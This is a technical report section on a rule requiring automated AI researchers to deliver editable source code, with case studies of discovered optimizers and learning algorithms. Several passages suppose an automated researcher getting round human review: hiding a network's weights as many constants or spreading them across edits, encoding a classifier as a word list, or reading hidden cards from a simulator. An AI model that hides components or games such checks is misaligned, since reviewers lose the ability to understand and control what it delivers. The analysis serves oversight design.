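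### Bans on learned models and fixed skeletons

A ban on calls to learned models covers models that the program loads from a file or reaches through a remote service. A laboratory can enforce it without reading any code, by running the program in a closed environment that has no network connection and contains only approved files. This blocks calls that a search through the text would miss, such as when the program assembles a file name while it runs. But it does not block weights written into the program text or networks that the program trains itself. The ban also needs a definition of a learned model, because a straight line fitted to past experiments has two learned numbers and few people would want to forbid it.

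Another approach is to fix the structure of the program and let the research system change only certain named functions. AlphaEvolve, a program-search system from Google DeepMind, works with such code skeletons. Reviewers then know where to look, and the system cannot change the evaluation or the code that loads files. A function that receives a gradient and returns a step also has a clear purpose, so a reviewer can test it on its own.

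A skeleton does not restrict what the function contains, though, so a function could still hold 125 lines of numbers. A skeleton also rules out improvements outside the chosen functions. A system with access only to the optimizer function could not have found the improvement that autoresearch got from halving the batch size.

### OPTScientist's typed language

A stricter option is to replace Python with a small language that can express only the kind of result people want. *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng et al., July 2026) does this for optimizers. Its agents write short programs in a purpose-built language, and a compiler turns each one into ordinary training code.

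Every program computes an update U from the gradient, and the training loop then changes the weights by θ ← θ − ηU, where η is the learning rate. The program declares its constants, says what it remembers from one step to the next, and ends with the update. An optimizer that moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction given by the recent gradients, takes three lines:

```
hparam b = 0.95
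state avg = b * avg + (1 - b) * grad
update = sign(avg)
```

An optimizer's state, or memory, can hold one number per weight, as here, one per row, column or block of a weight matrix, or a single number for the whole optimizer. The operators that Li and colleagues list include arithmetic, square roots, averages over rows and columns, and the matrix operation central to Muon. None of them can open a file, call a service or load a network. Adam fits into six lines and a simplified Muon into four.

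Every expression in the language has a type, such as a single number, a vector, a matrix or one value per row. The compiler rejects a program that applies a matrix operation to a vector, or whose update has a different shape from the weights it should change. It does this before any training, so a malformed program wastes almost no compute.

Four agent roles share the search. One proposes a hypothesis, another writes several programs to test it, a third compiles, repairs and runs them, and the last scores the results. Candidates must perform well on models of four sizes, from 50 million to 514 million weights. When the search stalls, the system may add a new word to the language, but only as shorthand for a combination of existing operators. This restriction helps keep the programs legible, because an arbitrary new operator could be a neural network with a harmless name.

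The best program, RS-MR, is a variant of Muon. It keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix, scales the rows to the same size, and applies Muon's matrix operation. It then divides the result by a damping factor and multiplies each block of the matrix by two gates between 0 and 1. The gates are close to 0 where the update conflicts with the current gradient, or where the running average has often conflicted with the gradient. The formula contains about eight constants.

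Li and colleagues tested RS-MR on a language model with 1.1 billion weights, trained for 3,000 steps on about 3.15 billion tokens. It reached 0.7984 bits per byte, against 0.8029 for Muon and 0.8984 for AdamW, and was ahead of Muon at every measurement. It improved on Muon by 0.57% and used 0.39% more optimizer memory. AdamW did so much worse that poor tuning may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues report one score per optimizer and don't give the spread between repeated runs. They found nine other programs that beat Muon, and the best five differ by less than 0.0001, so a laboratory could choose the simplest of those five with practically no loss in performance.

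Because the program is so short, a reader can discover things about it without running it. The damping factor is

α = 1 + 0.3 · σ(r / 0.1),

where r measures the size of the averaged gradient and is never negative. For such inputs σ lies between 0.5 and 1, so α always lies between 1.15 and 1.3. The factor therefore does little that a slightly lower learning rate would not do, and it may be possible to delete it. Nobody could make such an observation by looking at OPEN's thousand weights. Why RS-MR beats Muon remains an open question, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so the program is readable but not explained.

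Li and colleagues did not run the same agents with the same computing budget in unrestricted Python, so it is unknown how much the restriction hurt the results. It might even have helped, because free code search, they write, often produces invalid programs, and their compiler discards those before they use any training time. RS-MR updates only weight matrices and leaves the embeddings, the output layer and all other weights to AdamW. The language cannot express a change to the architecture, the data or the batch size, and it excludes any operation its designers did not foresee. Each part of development would need a similar language of its own, and it is hard to imagine what the operators would be for data filters.

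Even this language does not completely exclude neural networks. A small network needs only multiplication, addition and a function such as σ, all of which the language provides, and Li and colleagues describe no limit on the number of constants. An agent could therefore write OPEN's weights as a thousand declarations. These would be very easy to count, but someone would still have to decide how many to allow.

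### A draft rule

No single definition closes all the gaps, but several of them fit together in a few lines:

An automated researcher must deliver source text in the form that a person would edit, including the source of any program that writes further code or selects data. The code may open only the files, and call only the services, on a list that people maintain. The only trained networks it may use are the model it is training and those on the list. Each component, such as an optimizer or a filter, may contain at most thirty fitted values of up to four digits each, with a comment explaining what each value does. A person must read and approve anything else.

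The limit of thirty is arbitrary, but it leaves room for RS-MR's constants and for the 24 topic proportions in Olmo 3's data mixture. Thirty four-digit values hold only about 400 bits, compared with OPEN's 32,000. The limit applies per component, not per edit, because otherwise an agent could add OPEN's weights over 34 edits. The rule doesn't require a typed language, but where one exists, it would make the third line easy to check.

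Adam is a plain formula with three constants and a learning rate. It loads nothing and fits on a few lines, so it counts as human-readable code. RS-MR would also count if someone added comments explaining its constants.

A formula with forty fitted constants takes up perhaps ten lines and contains no long run of numbers, so deblob-check would not flag it, but the third line of the rule stops it. The research system can then try to simplify the formula by removing constants that have no effect, like the −0.06 above, and measuring the score again after each removal. If more than thirty remain, a person has to decide, and a sensible test is whether anyone can write comments explaining what the constants do. If nobody can, the formula should be treated like a network with forty weights. A formula with 29 unexplained constants fails the same test, which is why the rule requires comments as well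 as limiting the number of constants.

*A program that calls a small classifier.* Suppose a data filter uses a fastText model to score web pages. The filter passes if the model is on the list and fails if the research system has trained a new one. Pasting the new model's weights into the program breaks the third line, and training it at the start of every run breaks the second. The system might then list the 5,000 words that the classifier rated highest and count how many appear on each page. That program contains few numbers and anyone can read it, but the word list preserves much of what the classifier learned. The rule therefore covers fitted values, which include words. The word list would need a person's approval, and so would a new tokenizer with its 100,000 entries.

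## Getting research results in the form of programs

The draft rule requires an automated researcher to deliver source code that a person could edit, so a laboratory needs research methods that produce programs. Researchers have found learning algorithms in this form by evolving formulas through random edits, by having a language model write candidates, and by training a neural network and then replacing it with a formula. In the best-known examples of each method, the search started from a human-designed algorithm, and people did the final simplification.

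### Evolving formulas

Evolutionary search treats a program as a list of statements, changes it at random, and keeps the versions that score well. An early example, AutoML-Zero (Real et al., 2020), assembled whole learning algorithms from basic operations on numbers, vectors and matrices. It did not start from a human-written algorithm, and it tested the results on toy tasks.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for only one component, the optimizer, but wanted one that would work on large models. Each candidate was a function that received a weight w, its gradient g and the learning rate. It could also store two variables, m and v, between steps. AdamW stores two as well, so no candidate could need more memory than it does. The function consisted of assignments, each applying one of about 45 mathematical functions to variables or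 constants. Chen and colleagues left out loops and conditions because these had not helped in early trials.

The search ran as follows:

1. Fill a population of 1,000 programs with copies of AdamW.
2. Pick two programs at random and copy the one with the better score.
3. Change the copy by inserting a random statement, deleting one, or altering one argument.
4. Train a small model with the new optimizer, record the score, add the program to the population and remove the oldest one.
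5. Return to step 2.

The starting point mattered a great deal. Chen and colleagues also drew more than two million programs at random, and the best was still much worse than AdamW.

Evaluation also had to use little compute. Each test took up to about 20 minutes on a single TPU, Google's processor for neural networks. A search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Before any training, a quick analysis rejected programs whose variables had incompatible shapes and identified programs that repeated an earlier computation with different code. About 89% of the programs were such repeats. Even so, the whole project used about 3,000 TPU-days.

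Programs that score well on small tests may not work well at larger scale. The models that Chen and colleagues ultimately cared about took over 10,000 times as much computation as the test models. In many searches, the score on the small task kept rising after the score on a task 500 times larger had begun to fall. So they tested promising programs on a task ten times larger, then on one a hundred times larger, dropping any that failed to beat the baseline along the way.

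### From 21 statements to six

The program that became the optimizer Lion originally had 21 statements. One subtracted the variable v from itself, and another took the tangent of a constant. The method normally produces such leftovers because each edit changes only one statement, so a useful change that needs several edits has to pass through stages where some statements do nothing. By the end of a typical search, about 70% of the statements had no effect on the result.

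A computer can remove these automatically by tracing which statements the outputs depend on. This left 12 statements, which Chen and colleagues simplified by hand. They deleted an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size because the optimizer worked equally well without them. They also deleted a hyperbolic cosine because the next step overwrote its result before anything used it. Three other statements computed the sign of m by squaring m, taking the square root and dividing m by the result.

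The last simplification takes a little algebra. With rounded constants, the program computed

m = 0.1 g + 0.9 v

v_new = −0.1 g + 1.1 m.

Substituting the first line into the second gives

v_new = −0.1 g + 0.11 g + 0.99 v = 0.01 g + 0.99 v,

so v is an ordinary running average of the gradient, and the optimizer doesn't need to store m at all. The rounding is not quite harmless. The evolved constant was 1.109, which gives 0.998 in place of 0.99 and an average over about five times as many past steps. Lion is therefore a slightly different algorithm from the one that the search had scored, and it needed tests of its own, which Chen and colleagues ran.

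The finished optimizer renames the running average m and has six statements. At step t it computes

c_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η (sign(c_t) + λ θ_{t−1})

m_t = β₂ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t,

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99.

Take a weight of 0.5 with a running average of 0.02, a new gradient of −0.3, η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Then

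c = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012

θ = 0.5 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.500095

m = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168.

The weight goes up because the new gradient outweighs the average in c. The average barely changes and stays positive, so if the next gradient is near zero, the weight will go down again. The size of the gradient affects the step only through the sign of c, so a gradient of −30 would have produced the same step.

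Lion stores one number per weight, while Adam stores two. It has only four constants, so it easily meets the draft rule. Researchers can also partly explain it. When Chen and colleagues used a single average for both purposes, the optimizer did worse than AdamW and several others, so the two separate constants matter. Chen and colleagues also suggest that taking the sign adds noise, which can help a model handle data it has not seen. In one test, an image model trained with Lion fitted its training data less well than one trained with AdamW but was two percentage points more accurate on new images. But on a large, high-quality text dataset, language models with up to 7.5 billion weights reached the same loss with Lion as with an older optimizer.

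Later work has supported Lion's sign-based updates but exposed a weakness. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though the resulting optimizer kept Adam's scaling by gradient size and the search used training runs of only 500 steps. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that the sudden jump between −1 and 1 can prevent some models from converging, and that a variant called RLion uses the smooth arctangent function instead. Because Lion is a formula, researchers could identify the operation causing the problem and replace it.

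### Letting a language model write the candidates

A language model can introduce a new mechanism in a single edit, with variable names and comments, where random mutation would need many lucky steps. FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, found heuristics for packing items into bins in this way. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker.

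One of these algorithms, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), learns by playing a game against itself for many rounds. At every decision it records each action's regret, which is how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. It then plays actions in proportion to their accumulated positive regret. If three actions have regrets of 3, 1 and −2, it plays them with probabilities of ¾, ¼ and 0. Its final strategy is an average of the strategies from all rounds. The standard measure of its quality is exploitability, the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply.

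The code skeleton left three functions open to change:

- how to combine new regrets with old ones;
- how to turn regrets into a strategy;
- how to average the strategies.

The rest of the program, including the games and the scoring, stayed fixed. The search began with CFR+, an established version designed by people. At each step, AlphaEvolve chose a program with a good score and sent its code to Gemini 2.5 Pro to be improved. The model returned replacements for particular lines. AlphaEvolve ran the edited program for 1,000 rounds on four small games and added it to the pool if it worked. A fifth of the prompts were requests to simplify the code instead of adding to it.

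The best result, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games in a comparison with seven human-designed algorithms, and was among the top three on the others. Its code has comments throughout and about sixteen settings, within the draft rule's limit of thirty. It is also more complicated than it needs to be. One factor in the averaging gives less weight to rounds with large regrets, while another gives them more. The program then sets a minimum of 0.1 for the second factor, although its formula can never give less than 1.

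Li, Schultz and colleagues removed the mechanisms one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the typical factor by which exploitability changed, converted from the logarithms they report. A factor above 1 means the algorithm got worse without the mechanism.

| Change to VAD-CFR | Four training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Start averaging at once, without waiting 500 rounds | 180,000 | 100 |
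| Discount negative regrets as slowly as positive ones | 16,000 | 12 |
| Remove the forecast of the next regret | 11 million | 8 |
| Remove the 10% boost to positive regrets | 9 | 1.6 |
| Remove the adjustment for volatile regrets | 7 | 1.07 |
| Keep only the first three mechanisms | 6 | 0.76 |

The first three mechanisms account for most of the performance on new games, and each has an explanation. Early strategies are poor, so including them makes the average worse. The 500-round cutoff is exactly half of the 1,000 rounds that the search used for scoring, so a run of another length may need a different number. The forecast lets the strategy respond sooner by adding part of the latest regret a second time, on the assumption that the next regret will be similar.

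The discount helps actions that did badly at first to return. In round t, the algorithm multiplies an old negative regret by

t^(−0.1) / (t^(−0.1) + 1).

The formula gives a multiplier of ½ in the first round and still about ⅓ in the thousandth, although Li, Schultz and colleagues write that it quickly falls toward zero. Their conclusion still holds, because multiplying by ½ or less ten times leaves under a thousandth of the original regret. Anyone who has the formula can find and correct this kind of mistake in the explanation.

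The volatility adjustment, which gave VAD-CFR its name (volatility-adaptive discounted CFR), was nearly useless on new games. Li, Schultz and colleagues therefore wrote a shorter algorithm, WOP-CFR, with only the first three mechanisms and six constants. WOP-CFR's exploitability was typically six times higher than VAD-CFR's on the training games but about a quarter lower on new ones (last row of the table). The extra mechanisms had mostly fitted VAD-CFR to the training games. In this case, the more readable program also worked better on new games.

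They repeated the exercise with another family of algorithms, PSRO, which keeps a pool of strategies for each player and repeatedly adds the best reply to a mixture of them. The language model could rewrite the two functions that choose the mixture, one for expanding the pool and one for the final score. It produced two elaborate versions with different settings and schedules. Using the pool-expansion version for both purposes worked slightly better, and so did removing the schedules on new games. The hand-simplified replacement, PM-PSRO, takes each strategy's payoff, subtracts the pool's average payoff, and adds the difference to a running total. It then plays the strategies in proportion to their positive totals. PM-PSRO did slightly better than the original on new games.

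All of these algorithms come from a single AlphaEvolve run, so nobody knows whether another run would find the same mechanisms. The training and test sets also share some kinds of games, including poker, Goofspiel (a bidding game) and liar's dice. Li, Schultz and colleagues point out that deciding what to keep took human judgment. They see the language model as a source of proposals for researchers to test and simplify.

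### Separating general mechanisms from game-specific code

A program that plays many games mixes general methods with knowledge of particular games, so it is hard to tell what caused a good score. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) addressed this by evolving the two kinds of code separately. Their programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of a game and runs more simulations of the moves that look promising.

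The general part, in C++, decides which moves to explore, how to combine the results, and which move to play. The game-specific part suggests likely moves, estimates who is winning and, in games with hidden cards, estimates the opponent's hand. One process evolved the general mechanisms across 50 games, while others wrote the specific code for each game.

A mediocre search can look strong if it has an accurate estimate of who is winning. To correct for this, they compared each new mechanism m with PUCT, the search method used in AlphaZero, giving both the same game-specific code κ. If F is the average result and U_max the best possible one, the score is

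(F(m, κ) − F(PUCT, κ)) / (U_max − F(PUCT, κ)).

If a win counts as 1, PUCT averages 0.2 and the new mechanism averages 0.6, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, which means the new mechanism has closed half of the gap between PUCT's average and 1.

Across five separate runs, the evolved mechanisms ranked above PUCT in 65% of the training games, 62% of 19 other games designed by people, and 70% of 360 computer-generated games that the search had never used. These results suggest that the mechanisms are general, because the new games could not have shaped them. In 17 games where trained neural networks supplied the game knowledge, the figure was 53%, too close to half to show a difference. Specialized engines at medium and high strength still won nearly every game against the evolved programs.

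The most consistent mechanism, BIFV-MCTS, consists of short formulas. One multiplies the amount of exploration by

1 + 0.05 ln |A|,

where |A| is the number of legal moves. This adds 12% when there are 10 moves and 26% when there are 200. Another adds 25% in games with hidden information. A third lowers the estimated value of untried moves, and lowers it further as the number of simulations grows. A programmer can easily say what each formula does, but their separate contributions are unclear. Removing any one of them reduced performance in the games with neural networks and had mixed effects elsewhere, so they seem to work only in combination.

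The other runs reached similar ratings with different formulas. One avoided logarithms, and another gave recent simulations more weight. A laboratory with several such formulas could deliver the one that is easiest to explain, with little loss in rating.

The separation also makes it easier for a reviewer to know where to look for particular faults. Code that guesses hidden cards could instead read them from the simulator, so Li, Schultz and colleagues ran automatic checks on that function. They could also test it separately, and found that adding the evolved guesses did harm in Leduc, a small version of poker, raising exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21. The function inferred an opponent's cards from their actions, which an opponent can take advantage of by bluffing.

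### Training a network and writing down what it learned

A neural network can also serve as a temporary tool for finding a formula. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) did this for reinforcement learning. It started from PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far an agent's behavior can change in one update. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and let A be the action's advantage, or how much better it did than expected. Training aims to maximize rA, but PPO removes the incentive to raise the probability of a good action once r exceeds 1 + ε, or to lower that of a bad action once r is below 1 − ε.

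Lu and colleagues replaced this fixed limit with a penalty f(r, A), subtracted from rA, and had a small network learn its shape. The penalty could never be negative, and its value and slope had to be zero at r = 1, where nothing has changed. Under ideal conditions, an existing theory guarantees steady improvement for any penalty with these properties. They built the properties into the network's structure, so the guarantee did not depend on the weights.

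The network had 1,152 weights, about as many as OPEN. To train it, Lu and colleagues changed the weights slightly at random, trained agents from scratch with each changed network, and moved the weights toward the changes that had produced the best agents. They used a single task, teaching a simulated robot called Ant to walk. The network started close to PPO's own penalty. A larger network that started from nothing and trained on five tasks rediscovered part of PPO's limit but performed much worse.

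The resulting algorithm, Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), beat PPO on tasks it had not been trained on. The network received eight inputs, but all of them were computed from r and A. Lu and colleagues could therefore draw its entire behavior as a map with r on one axis and A on the other. They found two consistent features:

- For actions that did well, the incentive to raise the probability fades gradually, where PPO cuts it off at a fixed point.
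- For actions that did badly, the agent first lowers the probability, but the incentive reverses if the probability falls too far. The agent keeps trying such actions occasionally.

They then wrote a formula with both features by hand and called it Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO, unrelated to the direct preference optimization used for Olmo 3):

f(r, A) = ReLU((r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A / α)) if A ≥ 0

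f(r, A) = ReLU(log(r)A − β tanh(log(r)A / β)) if A < 0,

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. As before, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero; tanh is a curve that rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1.

Two examples illustrate these features. For a good action with A = 1, the net incentive (r − 1)A − f equals 2 tanh((r − 1) / 2). Raising the probability by 50% gives 0.49, tripling it gives 1.52, and no increase gives more than 2. PPO with ε = 0.2 would give 0.2 for both the 50% increase and the tripling. For a bad action with A = −1, the quantity rA − f is largest when r is about 0.56, so the update pushes the probability down to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it goes lower.

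The formula left out sharp spikes that the network's map had near r = 1. When Lu and colleagues added them, performance did not improve, and they concluded that the spikes were probably a side effect of the network's design. Without the spikes, DPO performed about as well as LPO. It also kept the guarantee, since they checked that the formula has the required properties. They had to understand the network to write the formula, so the formula came with an explanation. They add that the method may have adapted to details of the PPO software it was built on.

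The draft rule allows this route. The network helps find the formula, but the delivered program neither contains nor calls the network, and a reviewer can judge the formula without it.

### Automated symbolic distillation

Lu and colleagues needed people to study the map and find a suitable formula. Symbolic distillation automates this work:

1. Choose many inputs, preferably ones that occur in real training, and record the network's output for each.
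2. Search for formulas that reproduce these outputs. The usual method is evolutionary. It stores each formula as a tree of operations, changes parts of a tree at random, and, as Goldie and colleagues describe for symbolic evolution in general, can also swap branches between two trees.
3. Score each formula by its error plus a penalty for length, and keep the most accurate formula of each length.
4. Pick one, put it in the network's place, and train models with it.

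Scoring a formula in step 3 takes a fraction of a second because it only requires comparing numbers with the recorded outputs. The search that found Lion had to train a model to score each candidate.

The last step is necessary because a small error in the formula can grow. An update rule changes the weights, which determine the gradients it receives next. A formula that nearly matches the network on the recorded inputs may therefore lead training into situations where nobody has compared the two.

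The method works best with two or three inputs and quickly gets harder with more. A formula with ten operations that each take two arguments has 20 arguments. Nine of them are the results of other operations, which leaves 11 places for an input. For any one arrangement of the operations, there are 2¹¹ (2,048) ways to fill those places from two inputs and 20¹¹ ways from twenty, which is 10¹¹ times as many. Recording the network's behavior also gets harder. Ten values for each input make 100 combinations with two inputs and 10²⁰ with twenty. With twenty inputs, the recorded examples therefore leave most of the network's behavior untested, and people can't draw a map with that many axes.

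Lu and colleagues gave their network only r and A, partly because they expected that many inputs would make the result hard to analyze. They considered adding information such as the progress of training, which might have improved the algorithm. Networks with memory are especially hard to analyze, since their output can depend on all their earlier inputs. A laboratory that plans to distill a network should therefore restrict its inputs before training it. Distilling a large network that someone else designed for performance is much less likely to produce a short formula.

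### Choosing a method

Evolving formulas suits small components like optimizers, where people can list the useful operations in advance and a test takes minutes. It is a poor fit for reinforcement learning, and Goldie and colleagues left it out of their experiments because each test needs a simulation that takes a lot of computation and a graphics processor cannot easily run many differently structured programs at once. A graphics processor can efficiently run many networks that differ only in their weights, which favors training a network first when the component has few inputs and a theory or an existing algorithm limits what the network can do.

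Language models are the better choice when the improvement may be a new mechanism that nobody has thought to include in a list of operations. They need a working program to start from, a skeleton that protects the evaluation, and a score that a computer can calculate. Researchers can combine language models with a restricted language like OPTScientist's, but this excludes some ideas.

The search procedure may matter less than its developers think. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares elaborate systems with two simple methods. The first samples many programs independently from a language model and keeps the best. The second samples a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and samples another batch.

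They tried both methods on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine, and sampling in batches did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems. In machine learning competitions, batches beat a specialized system on six of ten. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so the exact counts could easily change, but results were similar in several areas, so the complicated systems probably don't have a large advantage.

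The way people set up a problem made more difference than the choice of method. On one mathematical problem, every method improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement of circles in a square in three out of three runs with the advice, and in one out of three without it.

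These results affect how to interpret AlphaEvolve's successes. Li, Schultz and colleagues compared their game algorithms with human-designed ones but not with programs from simple sampling, so it is unknown how much the evolutionary procedure contributed. The skeleton with its three open functions, the choice of CFR+ as a starting point and the exact calculation of exploitability may account for much of the success. This is good news for a laboratory under a code-only rule, since people write all of these and can review them before the search begins.

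Noisy scores are a risk for all of the methods. Gideoni and colleagues had several systems design scaffolds for solving competition mathematics, using about a hundred test answers to score each design. The winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new problems, and all did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Most of them had won by luck. Retesting the best fifth of the designs with more repetitions led to a better choice, at about half the cost of testing every design that thoroughly. Retesting also saves reviewers from studying the code of mechanisms that won by luck, which contains no explanation for their success.

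## Measuring the performance given up

A code-only rule costs performance whenever a neural network would do some job better than the best available program. To measure the loss, a laboratory has to run two searches, one that may deliver a network and one that must deliver a program. If S_net and S_code are the best scores, and higher is better, the relative loss is

(S_net − S_code) / S_net.

S_code should include programs that people have already written. The rule allows AdamW, for example, so a developer whose automated search finds nothing better can keep using it.

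### What a fair comparison requires

Both searches need the same computing budget, and both results need the same amount of tuning. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) shows how much tuning matters. Its learned optimizer is a network with 37,389 weights that determines how to combine gradients from different stretches of past training. On a small image model, it reached an accuracy of 31.2%, against 25.4% for Adam at its originally recommended settings. After a search for better settings, Adam reached 32.4% and AdamW 33.5%, so the learned optimizer had led because Adam was badly tuned.

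Tuning AdamW, however, took 17 training runs and 7.52 hours on a graphics processor, while training the learned optimizer took 0.87 hours. The comparison without tuning is more relevant to a developer who can do only one run.

Comparing optimizers at equal running time instead of equal numbers of updates can also reverse their ranking. Choi and colleagues trained a small language model for a fixed number of updates. Their optimizer reached a loss of 4.280, and an older learned optimizer called VeLO reached 4.229, where lower is better. But VeLO takes longer per update. When their optimizer finished, VeLO's loss was still higher, and VeLO needed more time to overtake it.

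A comparison should report scores on the tasks used in the search (in-distribution) and on other tasks (out-of-distribution). Out-of-distribution scores matter more to a developer of large models, because nobody can afford to run a search at full scale. The other tasks also have to stay hidden from the search. *DiscoGen* (2026), a generator of algorithm-discovery problems, scores programs on both known and hidden tasks. But an automatic prompt optimizer wrote one prompt for it that includes an instruction to expect hidden test tasks and the best test score so far on a game called Asterix, so an agent that reads the prompt already knows something about the test.

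### Goldie and colleagues' comparison

Goldie and colleagues compared the options directly. They took several parts of a reinforcement learning system and produced them in up to four ways:

- They trained a neural network to do the job, which they call black-box learning.
- They trained a second network to imitate the first, either at the same size or with layers half as wide.
- They fitted a formula to the first network by symbolic distillation.
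- They had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, propose programs. It started from a program written by people, saw the score of each attempt, and wrote the next one.

One of the parts was PPO's penalty on large changes in behavior, which Lu and colleagues had also learned with a network. Another was a simple optimizer whose eight inputs were the weight, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. Goldie and colleagues also tested OPEN, with and without a memory. This more elaborate optimizer has 20 inputs, including how far training has progressed, how deep in the network a weight lies, and how active the neuron behind it is. The last part was LPG, the large learned update rule.

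For most parts, the search used either the walking robot Ant or four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games. The tests covered ten tasks: the four games, four simulated robots, a pole-balancing task and a survival game. LPG learned on small grid worlds and was then tested on the MinAtar games. Goldie and colleagues ran each finished algorithm with 16 random seeds per task, divided the scores by the original network's average, and took the mean of the middle half of the results to keep a few extreme runs from deciding the outcome.

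| Part | Formula fitted to the network | Programs proposed by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in PPO | About as good as the network | Worse on training tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimizer, 8 inputs | Poor | Clearly best on both |
| OPEN without memory, 20 inputs | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory, 20 inputs | Not tried | Better than the network on new tasks |
| LPG | Not tried | Not tried |

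The proposed penalties stayed close to PPO, which is probably why they worked on new tasks. One of them has a flaw that anyone can find by reading its code. The program multiplies a positive factor by the advantage A and replaces negative results with zero. For an action that did badly, A is negative, so the penalty is always zero and, unlike in PPO, nothing limits how far an update can lower that action's probability. A programmer could restore the limit in one line and test whether its absence caused the weak scores on the training tasks.

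The simple optimizer's large win overstates its advantage. The proposed programs used a learning rate that Goldie and colleagues had tuned separately for each task, starting from plain gradient descent. The tuned values range from 0.00025 for pole balancing to 1.17 for one of the games, a factor of almost 5,000. The network had to work on all ten tasks without this tuning. Its training on Ant also failed outright, so on that task the programs beat a network that had learned nothing.

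With OPEN's 20 inputs, both methods of producing code failed. Symbolic distillation on Ant produced a formula that moves every weight by about 0.0004 in the same direction, plus some noise. The formula does not use the gradient's direction, so it cannot learn. o3-mini's program for Ant uses the gradient, but it multiplies each update by one minus the layer's depth, which runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last, so the last layer never changes. The program also divides by the neuron's activity plus 0.0000001. If a neuron is completely silent, this multiplies its updates, including some deliberately added noise, by ten million. Goldie and colleagues conclude that the model could not use the additional inputs correctly, and the code supports this conclusion.

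This failure is weak evidence of what a developer would lose, because nobody would have to use the broken program. In the test of OPEN with memory, o3-mini started from Adam, and its best program was very similar to Adam. That program beat the network on new tasks, though again with a learning rate tuned for each task. The network had done well on the games it was trained on but had overfitted to them.

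For LPG, Goldie and colleagues could not find a suitable published algorithm for the language model to start from, and they could not use symbolic distillation because the network has memory and 19 inputs. A second network trained to imitate LPG had a higher average score on new games, though with wide margins of error. A code-only rule would exclude both networks.

Goldie and colleagues also rated each method on other qualities. Programs ran faster in use than networks, and the language model needed far fewer trial runs than black-box learning. They rated interpretability as good for the proposed programs, medium for the fitted formulas and bad for the networks. These ratings are their own judgment, and they did not ask programmers to predict what any of the algorithms would do.

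The networks had the advantage of a much larger search budget, since systems like the one o3-mini worked in usually test only tens of programs, but the proposed optimizers had the advantage of tuned learning rates. A more serious limit is that Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once. The 16 seeds show how reliably a finished algorithm trains an agent, but not whether a second search would have found an equally good algorithm. Also, o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, is far weaker than the models that write code now.

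### DiscoRL

DiscoRL is the strongest case for allowing neural networks. Oh et al. (2025, *Nature*), at Google DeepMind, wanted a reinforcement learning rule that no one had designed. Ordinary rules use a formula to turn an agent's experience into a loss, whereas DiscoRL defines the loss with a neural network called the meta-network.

The agent chooses actions as usual and also makes extra predictions whose meaning isn't set in advance. The meta-network receives the agent's predictions, actions and rewards, and returns targets for both the actions and the predictions. The agent then updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The extra predictions acquire a meaning only if predicting something helps the agent learn.

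Training the meta-network works like this:

1. Start with random weights φ, so that the update rule is random too.
2. Let a large population of agents learn, each in its own environment, all with the same meta-network.
3. Measure how well they perform after their updates, J(θ(φ)), where θ stands for the agents' weights.
4. Compute the meta-gradient dJ/dφ, which tells how a small change in the meta-network would have improved the agents, and change φ accordingly.
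5. Repeat from step 2.

DataRater, the data-scoring network described earlier, uses the same kind of calculation. The calculation needs a lot of computing power because the gradient has to pass back through the agents' learning steps. Oh and colleagues built a system that could handle hundreds of agents in parallel.

The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than earlier hand-designed rules. This score is again a mean over the middle half of the results. Atari scores are usually scaled so that a human player's level is 1, and on that scale Disco57's agents typically scored about fourteen times as high as a person.

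That score comes from the same games the rule had learned from, so the transfer tests are more impressive. Oh and colleagues applied Disco57 without further training to ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and to DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training environments to produce a second version, Disco103. They also tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which neither version had learned from. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing rules or was competitive with them on several benchmarks. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than the agents used to find it.

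The rule improved as its training environments became more numerous, diverse and complex, which a formula written by a person does not do. If the improvement continues, a laboratory with more environments will have a better learning rule, and a developer restricted to human-readable code will fall further behind each year.

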